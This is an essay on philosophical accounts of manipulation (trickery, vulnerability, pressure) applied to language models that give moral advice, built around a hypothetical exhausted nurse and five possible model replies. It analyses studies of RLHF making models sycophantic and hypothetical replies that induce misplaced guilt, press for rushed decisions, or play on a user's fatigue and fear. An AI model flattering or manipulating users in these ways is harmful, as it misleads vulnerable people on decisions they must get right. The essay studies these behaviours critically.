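# Trickery and vulnerability accounts of manipulation, applied to AI systems that give moral advice

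## Manipulation, persuasion and a model that gives moral advice

Manipulation is a form of influence that most people find objectionable and that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what defines it. Some think manipulating people means tricking them into a mistake, while others think it means exploiting a weakness, such as tiredness, insecurity or a wish for approval. The dispute used to matter mainly to people who worked on medical consent, advertising and politics. It now also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these programs moral questions and often reveal in their messages what state they are in.

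### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that the person can assess. Coercion uses a threat to make refusal so bad for someone that nobody could reasonably expect them to refuse. Some influence is neither, as in a medical ethics example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor wants a patient to take a necessary drug. Instead of arguing or forcing the issue, the doctor makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the patient, intimidated and anxious to stay on good terms, agrees. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward, and agreed without being convinced that the drug was a good idea. Faden and her co-authors counted such cases as manipulation.

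Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion would include cases that are not obviously manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day, and a gruesome picture of a smoker's lungs may tell the smoker nothing new. Neither is an argument or a threat. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of separating manipulation from its neighbours the demarcation problem. They add that philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well as types of influence either, which further weakens a purely negative definition.

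The philosopher Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances, as when a party redraws electoral districts. Situational manipulation matters less here because a model that only gives advice can affect what a person believes, feels, wants or attends to, but doesn't change her circumstances.

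### Two questions about manipulation

What manipulation is and why it is wrong are separate questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question and the evaluation question. Conflating them causes problems. If we define manipulation as every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and add that it is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by argument, which hardly anyone believes. Jongepier and Klenk, drawing on the philosopher Allen Wood, also point out that people cite manipulation to explain what is wrong with, say, a social media feed. That explanation loses much of its force if "manipulative" already means "wrong".

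Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. An interrogator seems justified, for example, in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. A common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations may outweigh that wrong. On this view, it would still have been better if the interrogator had succeeded by plain argument. Others think the presumption against manipulation can disappear altogether, as it does for misdirection in a game.

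Manipulation is usually said to be wrong because it harms people, undermines their autonomy, or treats them as devices to operate. A case in the *Encyclopedia* challenges the first two explanations. A woman has decided, on her own, to leave an abusive partner, and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He has done her good and helped her keep to her own decision, yet it still seems that he should have found another way if there was one. A defender of the autonomy explanation can answer that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the longer run. Whether or not that answer succeeds, a model that manipulated its users only towards good decisions would be in much the same position as the friend.

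### The main families of account

Answers to the identification question fall into rough groups, and some theories belong to more than one. On one view, manipulation bypasses reason, either by avoiding deliberation completely or by staying hidden from it. On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to lead someone into a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention, as Iago does to Othello. Pressure accounts start from nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, and treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The vulnerability account, which descends from a definition Joel Rudinow gave in 1978, says that manipulation plays on a weakness in how the person decides. Michael Klenk's indifference account places the fault in the influencer, whose choice of method isn't aimed at revealing reasons to the target.

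The bypassing and pressure accounts each have trouble accounting for all manipulation on their own. Guilt trips often work on people who can see exactly what is going on, so manipulation need not be hidden or switch off deliberation. The pressure account leaves out Iago, who manipulates people without needing to pressure them. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

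Under the remaining three accounts, whether an exchange is manipulative depends on different facts. Under the trickery account, it depends on what state of mind the influencer is trying to produce and whether that state would be faulty. Under the vulnerability account, it depends on what about this person made the influence work, and under Klenk's account, on how the influencer came to choose the words. Sceptics such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of conditions fits every case and prefer to ask how closely an influence resembles the clear cases.

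### How a language model comes to give moral advice

A language model can give moral advice even if nobody designed it to. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, which is full of sermons, advice columns, philosophy and family quarrels. They then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. After that, it will usually answer moral questions in much the same way as it answers questions about tax.

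People do ask AI models for moral advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of that group, and ethics was one of five subjects that shared most of the rest. These figures probably understate how much moral advice Claude gives, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to report a colleague could easily have gone under career.

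Many people who ask a model for moral advice want a verdict. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted users' requests by whether they hand the judgment over ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") or ask for help in making it (what might bear on whether the criticism was fair?). In two public collections of real prompts, more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging right and wrong handed the judgment over, compared with about 45% of requests about choosing an action. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, and the model told them what they "should" and "must" do. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some users who think through ethical dilemmas with a model and others who object to giving it any moral authority. In a May 2026 survey of American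 adults, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of language model users said they had felt manipulated, though people may mean very different things by the word. If *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is right, the influence can also last.

The second stage of training is where approval comes in. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a separate program that gives every reply a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

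σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen, and if A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This procedure does not distinguish a reply that people like because it is right from one they like because it agrees with them. It can therefore produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users more than is merited. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that a small amount of such training makes a model more sycophantic if the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones when the user is mistaken. To see how often this condition holds, they took factual questions, added a user's wrong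 answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. The test did not include moral questions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on moral questions by examining people's choices between replies. In three collections of these choices, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but by small margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For moral and interpersonal claims that the study's grading program classed as invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between replies. It was slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences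 in values. What a model learns from approval therefore seems to depend a good deal on whose approval it is and how the developers ask for it.

Developers also train models on signals other than approval. To improve Claude's advice about relationships, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented situations and had a separate copy of the model grade them against the company's written principles.

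### What a model can tell about the person asking

User-state inference is a model's estimate, from what a user writes or says, of how the user feels or how clearly the user can think. People often say outright that they are exhausted or have been crying. Other signs are fainter, such as a question asked for the third time in slightly different words, or an apology for asking at all. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model of this kind can draw on more than a list of keywords. This does not show that it judges a stranger's mood correctly. Short, misspelt messages, for example, may come from a tired person or from someone typing on a small keyboard.

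The company that runs the service may know more about a user than it can learn from the user's words. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals that include the account's age and the times of day it is active. That system estimates age, not tiredness, but a record of someone's usual hours would also show when she is up unusually late. Some services also give the model a profile of the user, or earlier conversations, along with the new question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

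A person's state also affects what they ask for. One of the 52 people who gave Cheng and colleagues their chat histories said they tend to let the AI decide when they are stressed or facing a big decision, and prefer to work things out themselves once life settles down. This is only one remark, but it describes someone who defers to the AI most when they are least able to check its answer.

### Why moral advice is a hard case

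If a model agrees with a user who insists that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1166, anyone can look up the date and see the mistake, but no such check exists for whether loyalty to a friend outweighs a duty to strangers. Cheng and colleagues point out that many of the personal questions people bring to models have no answer that everyone accepts, and depend on the user's own values and on facts that nobody fully has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allowed for this in their grading by giving claims that rest on faith, values or a moral framework a separate label from "valid" and "invalid".

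Not every moral question is open, however. Some moral claims were judged invalid in the same grading, and we do not need a theory of ethics to reject the idea that falsifying a record is fine so long as nobody notices. Moral decisions also depend in large part on ordinary facts, such as who could get hurt and how badly. People still disagree about how to weigh the considerations, and where they do, it is hard to say that an adviser has led someone into a mistake, because we would first have to say what the mistake was.

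The other difficulty is emotion. A reply that works on the user's feelings is suspicious from the start if the question is about dates, but not necessarily if it is a moral question. The Golden Rule asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is hard to believe that every such appeal is manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk make the related point that a negative emotion can be the rational response to injustice. Making someone feel guilty about what she plans to do may not be manipulation either, if the plan is seriously wrong. But once some emotional appeals count as legitimate, one has to say which, and that is very nearly the question that a definition of manipulation was supposed to answer.

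### The nurse's question

Suppose that at 1 a.m., after a double shift, a nurse asks a language model whether she should report a friend who falsified a safety record. Her messages show that she is exhausted, that she is afraid of being a bad person, and that she would like someone to tell her she is right. The model could reply in any of these ways:

1. It sets out the reasons for reporting her friend and the reasons against.
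2. It asks her to imagine the patients at risk.
3. It presses her to decide tonight.
4. It tells her that a good person would not hesitate.
5. It praises her and endorses whatever she is leaning towards.

The model is responding to the same messages in every case. Asking her to picture the patients and telling her what a good person would do both encourage her to report, while the praise encourages whatever she is already inclined to do. The list of reasons and the push to decide tonight favour neither course. None of the replies threatens her, and none has to include a false statement about the record or the patients.

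## Trickery accounts, on which manipulation induces a mistake

Trickery accounts model manipulation on lying. A liar tries to get someone to believe what the liar thinks is false, and a false belief fails to meet the standards for belief. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, extended this idea to desires and emotions. He defined acting manipulatively as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the ideals that govern them.

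He wanted a definition this wide because much manipulation involves no lie. Satan tempts the fasting Christ by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread, both true in the story. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. Neither case would count as manipulation if all manipulation were deception.

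### Levers and ideals

Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator uses to operate a person. Each lever has an ideal setting, and manipulation is the attempt to move a lever away from it.

Beliefs ought to be true. Attention also has an ideal, which is that people making a decision should have a belief in mind if and only if it is true and relevant. The "only if" rules out red herrings, which may be true but crowd out what matters. The "if" rules out omissions, as when a charity collecting for a good cause doesn't mention that a very large share of the money goes on overheads.

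A person's desires ought to follow her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. When her strongest desire is for something else, this is akrasia, or weakness of will, and tempting someone means trying to cause it. A desire that follows a false belief can still meet the ideal for desires. Skinner's desire to edge towards the door did not meet it, because he had no belief that there was any reason to go there.

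Emotions have to meet several conditions. The beliefs behind them must be true, and Othello's jealousy fails this condition because Desdemona is faithful. The emotion must also be of the right kind. In Noggle's example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and Paul, who dislikes her, makes Peter angry when regret would have been enough. Emotions also direct attention, as the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued, so they should make things stand out no more than their importance warrants. Suppose Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job just when they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Her anxiety is reasonable, but Jack has provoked it to influence an unrelated decision.

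### What the account explains

Iago can manipulate Othello mostly without outright lies. He drops hints about Desdemona and Cassio, Othello then treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, and Iago feeds his jealousy until it ends in murder. Othello's beliefs, attention and emotions all go wrong, and all three are mistakes under the trickery account. Gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's, also fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as tricking the victim into a faulty view of how reliable her own judgment is. A guilt trip fits because it produces guilt that is out of place or too strong.

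On Noggle's view, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction and not its method, which is the account's most useful feature for moral advice. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is not manipulating. A therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes she has reason to do is not manipulating either. Noggle calls the therapist's method "non-rational counselling". A list of forbidden techniques could not draw the distinction, because the same vivid description can be an honest appeal from one speaker and a trick from another. An emotional appeal is legitimate on this account if it aims to bring a feeling to the level that fits the situation. A model that asks the nurse to picture her patients isn't manipulating her if the risk to them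 is real and the picture isn't exaggerated.

This definition also leads easily to an explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Rational agents try to believe what is true and do what they have most reason to do, and the manipulator works against these efforts. Noggle says that this degrades people by failing to respect their rational and moral agency, though he allows that other considerations may outweigh this wrong.

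Claudia Mills put forward a narrower version in 1995. On her view, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle points out that his definition and hers nearly coincide for beliefs but differ when the manipulator offers no reasons at all. Skinner's students, for example, gave no argument for the hallway. A chatbot's moral advice usually comes with reasons, so Mills's version is often easier to apply to it.

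Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically against her self-interest, or probably so in the case at hand. This condition seems to be about whether the lapse itself, the false belief or excessive feeling, is bad for her, not whether the resulting decision is. Reporting a friend may end the nurse's friendship, but that alone doesn't make an argument for reporting manipulative. The word "typically" also allows a trick to count as manipulation when it happens to benefit its victim.

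One complaint about Noggle's definition is that it makes every deception a case of manipulation. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023), a thesis that defends and develops the account, accepts this implication and gives as a possible example a ticket seller who sends a rude passenger to the wrong platform. Shlomo Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* disputes the implication, and one may well think the ticket seller merely lied. This matters little for moral advice, since an adviser who lies to the nurse has wronged her whether or not we call the lie manipulation.

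### Whose standard counts

People disagree about what is true, what is relevant and how much anger or guilt a situation calls for, so a definition that refers to ideals has to say whose ideals it means. Noggle considered three options: objective ideals, what the target thinks is ideal for her, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. He doubted that anyone could formulate the objective ideals, and chose the influencer's view for two further reasons. It preserves the parallel with lying, since people who say what they believe are not lying even when they are wrong. It also means that influencers are always in a position to know whether they are manipulating someone, and a rule against manipulation would make little sense if people could not tell when they were breaking it.

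This choice implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, believing the fear is warranted, is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence. He would have us condemn him for his racism, and thinks the racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to hold such views. When Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser, Noggle answered similarly, comparing the advertiser to an eccentric who honestly preaches that the earth is flat and so is not lying.

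Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks the account must give more weight to whether the influencer's view of the target's ideal is valid. Noggle leaves it unclear whether influencers must try to put themselves in the other person's place before they decide what is ideal for her, and Werner argues for a requirement of this kind. Sincerity would then excuse less. An adviser who had never considered what the nurse's situation was like could not defend a reply by saying that it seemed right for her.

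Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Jason Hanna, for example, suggests that at least some manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that in fact make the target's deliberation worse. Hanna's formula covers only non-rational means, so it excludes an honest argument for a false conclusion. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard applies. If she is right, examples alone won't settle whose standard applies, and it makes sense to ask which standard is most useful.

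### Pressing a contested moral view

Suppose moral philosophers disagreed about whether the nurse should report her friend at once or warn her first and give her a day to own up. One model presses the nurse to report at once, and another presses her to give the warning. Each presents its view as the correct one and uses some emotion to do so.

By the influencer's standard, neither model leads the nurse astray as long as each believes its own view is correct. Whether a language model can believe anything in the relevant sense is a separate problem. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, notes that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. But even if we treat the models as sincere in their moral views, they can still mislead the nurse about how settled those views are. Suppose a model sets out both sides when asked about such cases in general,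 but tells the nurse that there is no serious argument for warning her friend. It has then given her a belief about the debate that is false by its own standard. On disputed matters, then, the influencer's standard mostly requires honesty about the dispute, and an adviser may argue hard for one side as long as the nurse can tell that there is another.

Noggle thought it was usually very hard to tell whether someone else is manipulating, because this requires knowing what that person considers true and fitting and how he expects his words to work. He recommended that people examine their own consciences. With a model, a tester can run at least one outside check that is hard to run on a friend: ask it the same question many times, on behalf of users who lean in different directions, and see whether it describes the matter as equally settled each time.

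Dunstan would also count some "bullshit" as manipulation, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that shows no regard for whether it is true. This covers a case that the influencer's standard misses. An adviser might urge the nurse to report while having no view about whether she should. He would not be trying to move her away from anything he thought ideal, but he could hardly be excused as sincere.

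The objective standard gives a different result. If the question has one right answer, the model that argues for the wrong one leads the nurse astray, even if it is sincere. This fits the thought that she needs to get the decision right, and that sincere advice can prevent this as much as dishonest advice can. But while the experts disagree, nobody can establish which model is misleading her, so a developer could not base a rule on this standard. And if there are no objective moral facts, the standard can apply only to the rest of the advice, such as whether the record really affected patients and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. One might reply that disagreement among experts makes certainty unwarranted on either side, so both models mislead her by sounding certain. But philosophers also dispute how far disagreement should lower anyone's confidence.

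By the target's standard, which model manipulates the nurse depends on her own views. If she thinks loyalty comes before almost everything, the model that presses her to report immediately pulls her away from what she regards as the right attitude, and the other model doesn't. For a colleague who puts patient safety first, the verdicts are reversed. If the standard is people's present opinions, anyone who appeals to feeling to talk a bigot out of bigotry counts as a manipulator, and a model could avoid manipulating its users by telling them all that they were already right. A defender can answer that most people also want to change their minds when they meet a good reason, so the standard should be how the nurse wants to form her views. That is more plausible, but influence can still change the standard itself. A model could first persuade her that loyalty is childish and then urge her to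 report, and by then her own ideals would favour reporting. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats this as an unsolved problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Human goals are partly undetermined and open to manipulation, so it is hard to state a principled difference between counsel and brainwashing.

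The influencer's standard seems the best of the three for writing rules, because an adviser can meet it even when nobody knows the right answer. It is weakest when a confident adviser doesn't recognize that a question is disputed, and Werner's requirement would help in that case.

### Nagging, charm and the appeal to akrasia

Trickery accounts have trouble with nagging, charm and emotional blackmail. People commonly call all three manipulation, yet it is hard to find the faulty belief or emotion that they are supposed to produce. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, need not mislead anyone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and what the nagging is for, and gives in without coming to think the phone is a good idea.

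Noggle's 1996 paper already had an answer for one such tactic, sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel knew his preference all along. According to Noggle, the sulking plays on her sympathy so that she gives his preference more weight than it deserves that evening. This explanation works if Gretel does overrate his preference. But sulking also makes the dinner worse, and if she gives in to avoid that, she may have weighed everything correctly.

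Noggle's more general answer is the Mistake Account. *Manipulation* (Noggle 2025) defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Such mistakes include adopting a false belief and acting against one's own better judgment, which is called akrasia. The parent still judges that the phone is a bad idea, but wants the noise to stop more than she wants to act on that judgment. Noggle claims that manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically in this way. Pressure then resembles temptation, which the earlier paper had explained as an attempt to produce akrasia, except that pressure offers relief instead of pleasure. Trickery and pressure are therefore two ways of getting someone to make a mistake, and Noggle traces the presumption against manipulation to the fact that making a mistake is bad.

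Michael Cholbi made a related suggestion in 2014. If resisting temptation wears down self-control, an effect psychologists call ego depletion, then a persistent manipulator may get people to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Psychologists have since had difficulty reproducing the effect, so the suggestion calls for some caution. Noggle's claim doesn't depend on ego depletion, since people can act against their better judgment even if resisting temptation doesn't wear down their self-control.

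Cohen doubts that pressure works through akrasia, and the *Encyclopedia* leaves open whether the claim is convincing. Cases that support the doubt are easy to find. A parent whose teenager nags her for a phone might correctly conclude that a month of peace is worth the price. She has no false belief and acts on her best judgment, but the teenager has still nagged her into buying it. Somebody who does a favour for a charming acquaintance may simply enjoy pleasing him, which need not be weak-willed.

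Noggle's defenders could reply in two ways. They could say that when giving in is the sensible choice, the teenager has only made refusal unpleasant, as a mild threat would, and has not manipulated anyone. But then the same nagging could be manipulation in one household and not in another, depending on the parent's state of mind. Or they could say that the nagging distorted the parent's judgment, so that she overvalued a month of peace. That must often be true, since people under pressure do overrate relief, but it would have to be true every time, and it is hard to see a reason to think so except that the theory requires it. The akrasia reply therefore seems to explain many cases of pressure but not all. The dispute continues, and De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation: A Debate*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*,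 with comments by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

The gap probably matters less for a chatbot than in a family. A chatbot can't spoil the nurse's dinner as a relative could, and she can close the window at any time. If it presses her to decide tonight, the pressure will most likely work by making her believe, falsely, that the matter can't wait, or by getting her to act while she still thinks she ought to sleep on it. Both are mistakes on Noggle's account. If a patient really is in danger before morning, she is not mistaken in believing that the matter is urgent.

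### Klenk's counterexamples

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that trickery is not necessary for manipulation, and his cases go beyond nagging. In the case most damaging to trickery accounts, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has made. Klenk says that Mark isn't trying to make her beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of any ideal. If Mark is bluffing, Klenk's claim is wrong, because Mark wants her to believe something false. If Mark means it, Carola may be right to eat, and neither a false belief nor akrasia explains what he has done to her. One could classify his words as a threat and so as coercion, but most people would also call them manipulative.

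His "hijacking" cases involve people whose minds are working as they should. A politician makes sexist remarks to anger the opposition, because he expects their anger to rally his own base. Anger is a fitting response to sexism, so he seems to have led nobody into a fault. But his opponents are missing a relevant fact, which is that he wants them to be publicly angry. Noggle's ideal for attention covers relevant facts that a manipulator deliberately leaves out, which is why the charity scam counts as manipulation. Klenk thinks it implausible to hold people to norms that apply only if they have full information. But the charity's donors also lacked full information, and the fault in that case lies with whoever withheld it.

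In the other hijacking case, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers the reply that the voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. He rejects it as nearly circular, because it would define manipulation as trying to make people break a norm against being manipulated. He is right about that reply, but the example has another weakness. Voters choose a person as well as a policy, and this politician presumably wants them to believe that she cares, which is ordinary deception. If they know she doesn't care, and vote for her because her arguments are good and she will keep her promises, it is no longer clear that she has manipulated anyone. Similarly, if a model gives the nurse sound arguments with no concern for her or her patients, it has not manipulated her on the trickery account, whereas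 on Klenk's own account the answer depends on why the influencer chose those means.

Klenk's last group of cases consists of paternalistic nudges, such as a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils will choose it. The manager wants them to eat well, and accepts at most as a side effect that they may choose for no good reason. Klenk concludes that the account picks out the wrong intention. But philosophers disagree about whether such nudges are manipulative at all, so the case is not strong evidence against a theory on which some of them are innocent. It does show that the account is narrow, because it requires the mistake to be intended. If a model exaggerates the danger to patients so that the nurse will do the right thing, the false belief is an intended means, and the case fits Noggle's definition. A model that merely puts the strongest reason first, expecting her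 to stop reading there, is closer to the cafeteria manager.

Klenk also wonders whether trickery is sufficient for manipulation. Suppose Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, but the only evidence Bart is disposed to trust favours Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and Bart forms a belief that is stipulated to be reasonable. The trickery account counts this as manipulation because Kelly thinks Bart has no good grounds for the belief, but Klenk is unsure. The account's verdict looks right, because Kelly has won a vote by offering a reason he knows is worthless, which is very nearly Mills's definition of manipulation.

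### "A good person would not hesitate"

In reply 4, the model tells the nurse that a good person would not hesitate to report her friend. If this influences her, it will probably be by making her feel guilty. On the trickery account, the reply is manipulative if that guilt is misplaced or excessive.

Guilt fits when someone has done wrong or means to. If the nurse had decided to say nothing because reporting would be awkward, and patients were in danger, guilt about that decision would fit, and a model that tried to make her feel it would be counselling her. But she has asked a question after a double shift and hasn't decided anything. Reply 4 invites her to feel guilty about hesitating, and it is not wrong to hesitate for one night over reporting a friend. Worry about the patients would fit, and so would sadness about the friendship. Producing guilt in their place repeats what Paul did when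 he turned Peter's regret into anger. If she had known for six months while the false record went on hiding a hazard, guilt about the delay would fit.

Even guilt about the right thing can be too strong. Noggle adds a qualification that matters here: since hardly anyone's mind is in an ideal state to begin with, manipulation is the attempt to move people further from the ideal than they already are. Let *g* be the guilt the nurse feels now, *f* the amount that would fit, and *d* the amount that the reply adds. The reply leaves her further from the ideal if

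|*g* + *d* − *f*| > |*g* − *f*|.

Suppose guilt is scored from 0 to 10 and the fitting amount is 4. If the reply adds 3 points, it brings a complacent colleague from 1 to the right level. The nurse already fears that she is a bad person. If she starts at 6, the same reply takes her to 9, so her guilt goes from 2 points too high to 5 points too high. Nobody can measure guilt like this, but the example shows how the same sentence can correct one person and mislead another. Noggle's standard uses the influencer's own estimates of these figures, and the nurse's messages are evidence for them. Her fear matters here only as a sign of how much guilt she already feels. Vulnerability accounts address whether it is wrong to play on the fear itself.

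Reply 4 also misdirects her attention to what her hesitation reveals about her. Whether she should report depends on such things as what her friend changed in the record, whether anyone is at risk and whether there could be an innocent explanation. What her hesitation reveals is an ethical question too, and asking "What would a good person do here?" can help because it starts her thinking about the case. But saying that a good person would not hesitate implies that thinking about it is already a failing.

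The claim is also false, at least on most views of what goodness involves. Good people hesitate before they report a friend because they can see what the friend stands to lose. So the reply offers a bad reason even if its conclusion is right. If she ought to report, it is because patients may be hurt, not because hesitating would show her to be a bad person.

The three standards can still give different verdicts on the reply. By an objective standard, it leads the nurse astray if her guilt would in fact be misplaced. By the influencer's standard, it does so only if the adviser also believes the guilt would be misplaced. A severe moralist who held that any delay is culpable would be giving sincere, perhaps cruel, advice. Noggle concedes that there are no well-established criteria for what emotion fits every situation. The target's standard helps this nurse least, because an over-scrupulous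 person is likely to believe that she ought to feel guilty, and the reply would then bring her closer to her own ideal.

A model could raise the question of blame without these faults by telling her that if she stays silent and someone is hurt, she will be partly responsible. That could make her feel as guilty as reply 4 would, but she would feel guilty about something she might do, and she could still ask whether the danger is real.

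## Vulnerability accounts, on which manipulation plays on a weakness

On the vulnerability account, an adviser who gets his way by playing on the nurse's fear of being a bad person has manipulated her, even if he has not given her a false belief or an excessive feeling.

### Rudinow's definition

In his survey of political manipulation, Noggle quotes a story from Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper on manipulation. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that they will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, say they talked him down, and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him. Rudinow thought it obvious that Smith had manipulated both the police and the officer.

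Smith deceived the police, who took him for a suicide risk, but not the officer, whom he had told exactly what he was going to do. So manipulation does not always involve deception. Rudinow's first definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, listed three methods: deception, pressure, and playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure because he thought it was manipulative only when directed at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. Under his final definition, someone attempts to manipulate a person if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers.

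*Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out a distinction he drew between resistible and irresistible incentives, which makes his reasoning easier to follow. An incentive is irresistible if turning it down would take heroism, madness or something equally extraordinary. Coercion uses irresistible incentives. Overtime pay is a resistible incentive, since some staff may decide the money isn't worth it, and nobody would call offering it manipulative. To differ from both coercion and ordinary offers, manipulative pressure must be pressure that most people could resist but that the manipulator thinks this person cannot. Suppose a manager says he will be disappointed if an employee leaves at five. Most employees can live with that, but if he says it to one of them because he knows she can't bear to disappoint anyone, he is manipulating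 her.

The word "supposed" means that the manipulator can be wrong about the weakness. If an adviser pressed the nurse because he thought her short, misspelt messages showed she was exhausted, he would be attempting to manipulate her even if she was wide awake and typing on a small keyboard.

Rudinow's definition fits nagging better than the trickery account does. The parent who correctly decides that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone has made no mistake, but the teenager may still have played on how badly she copes with noise. The definition fits the admitting officer less well, because his only apparent weakness was that he could not turn away a man brought in by the police. Noggle read Rudinow in 1996 as describing how one person manoeuvres another into a situation with very limited options. But if every limit on someone's options counts as a weakness, the word means little.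 For moral advice we need only the narrower idea of a weakness in how a person decides.

### Hidden influence

Rudinow's definition joins two methods with an "or", so it doesn't explain what makes both of them manipulation. One proposal is that both are hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting her decision-making vulnerabilities. Online manipulation is the use of information technology to do this. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

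Some of the vulnerabilities they have in mind are shared by nearly everyone. These include cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a standard of good reasoning, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears. Others are specific to a person, such as a particular fear or an unpaid bill. The longer article sorts vulnerabilities by where they come from:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with having a human body, so everyone has them.
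- Contingent vulnerabilities depend on circumstances. They are structural if they come from belonging to a group, for example a poor or persecuted one, and individual if they come from someone's own history, personality or habits.

These kinds of vulnerability can make each other worse. According to the paper, many communities of colour in America are watched more closely than white ones, so more information is available about their residents' individual weaknesses. The nurse's case is also mixed. Everyone gets tired, but her exhaustion tonight comes from a double shift, which she may have had to accept because people in her position can't easily refuse. Her exhaustion is also a passing vulnerability, which will be gone after a night's sleep, whereas a standing vulnerability, such as one due to age or illness, lasts.

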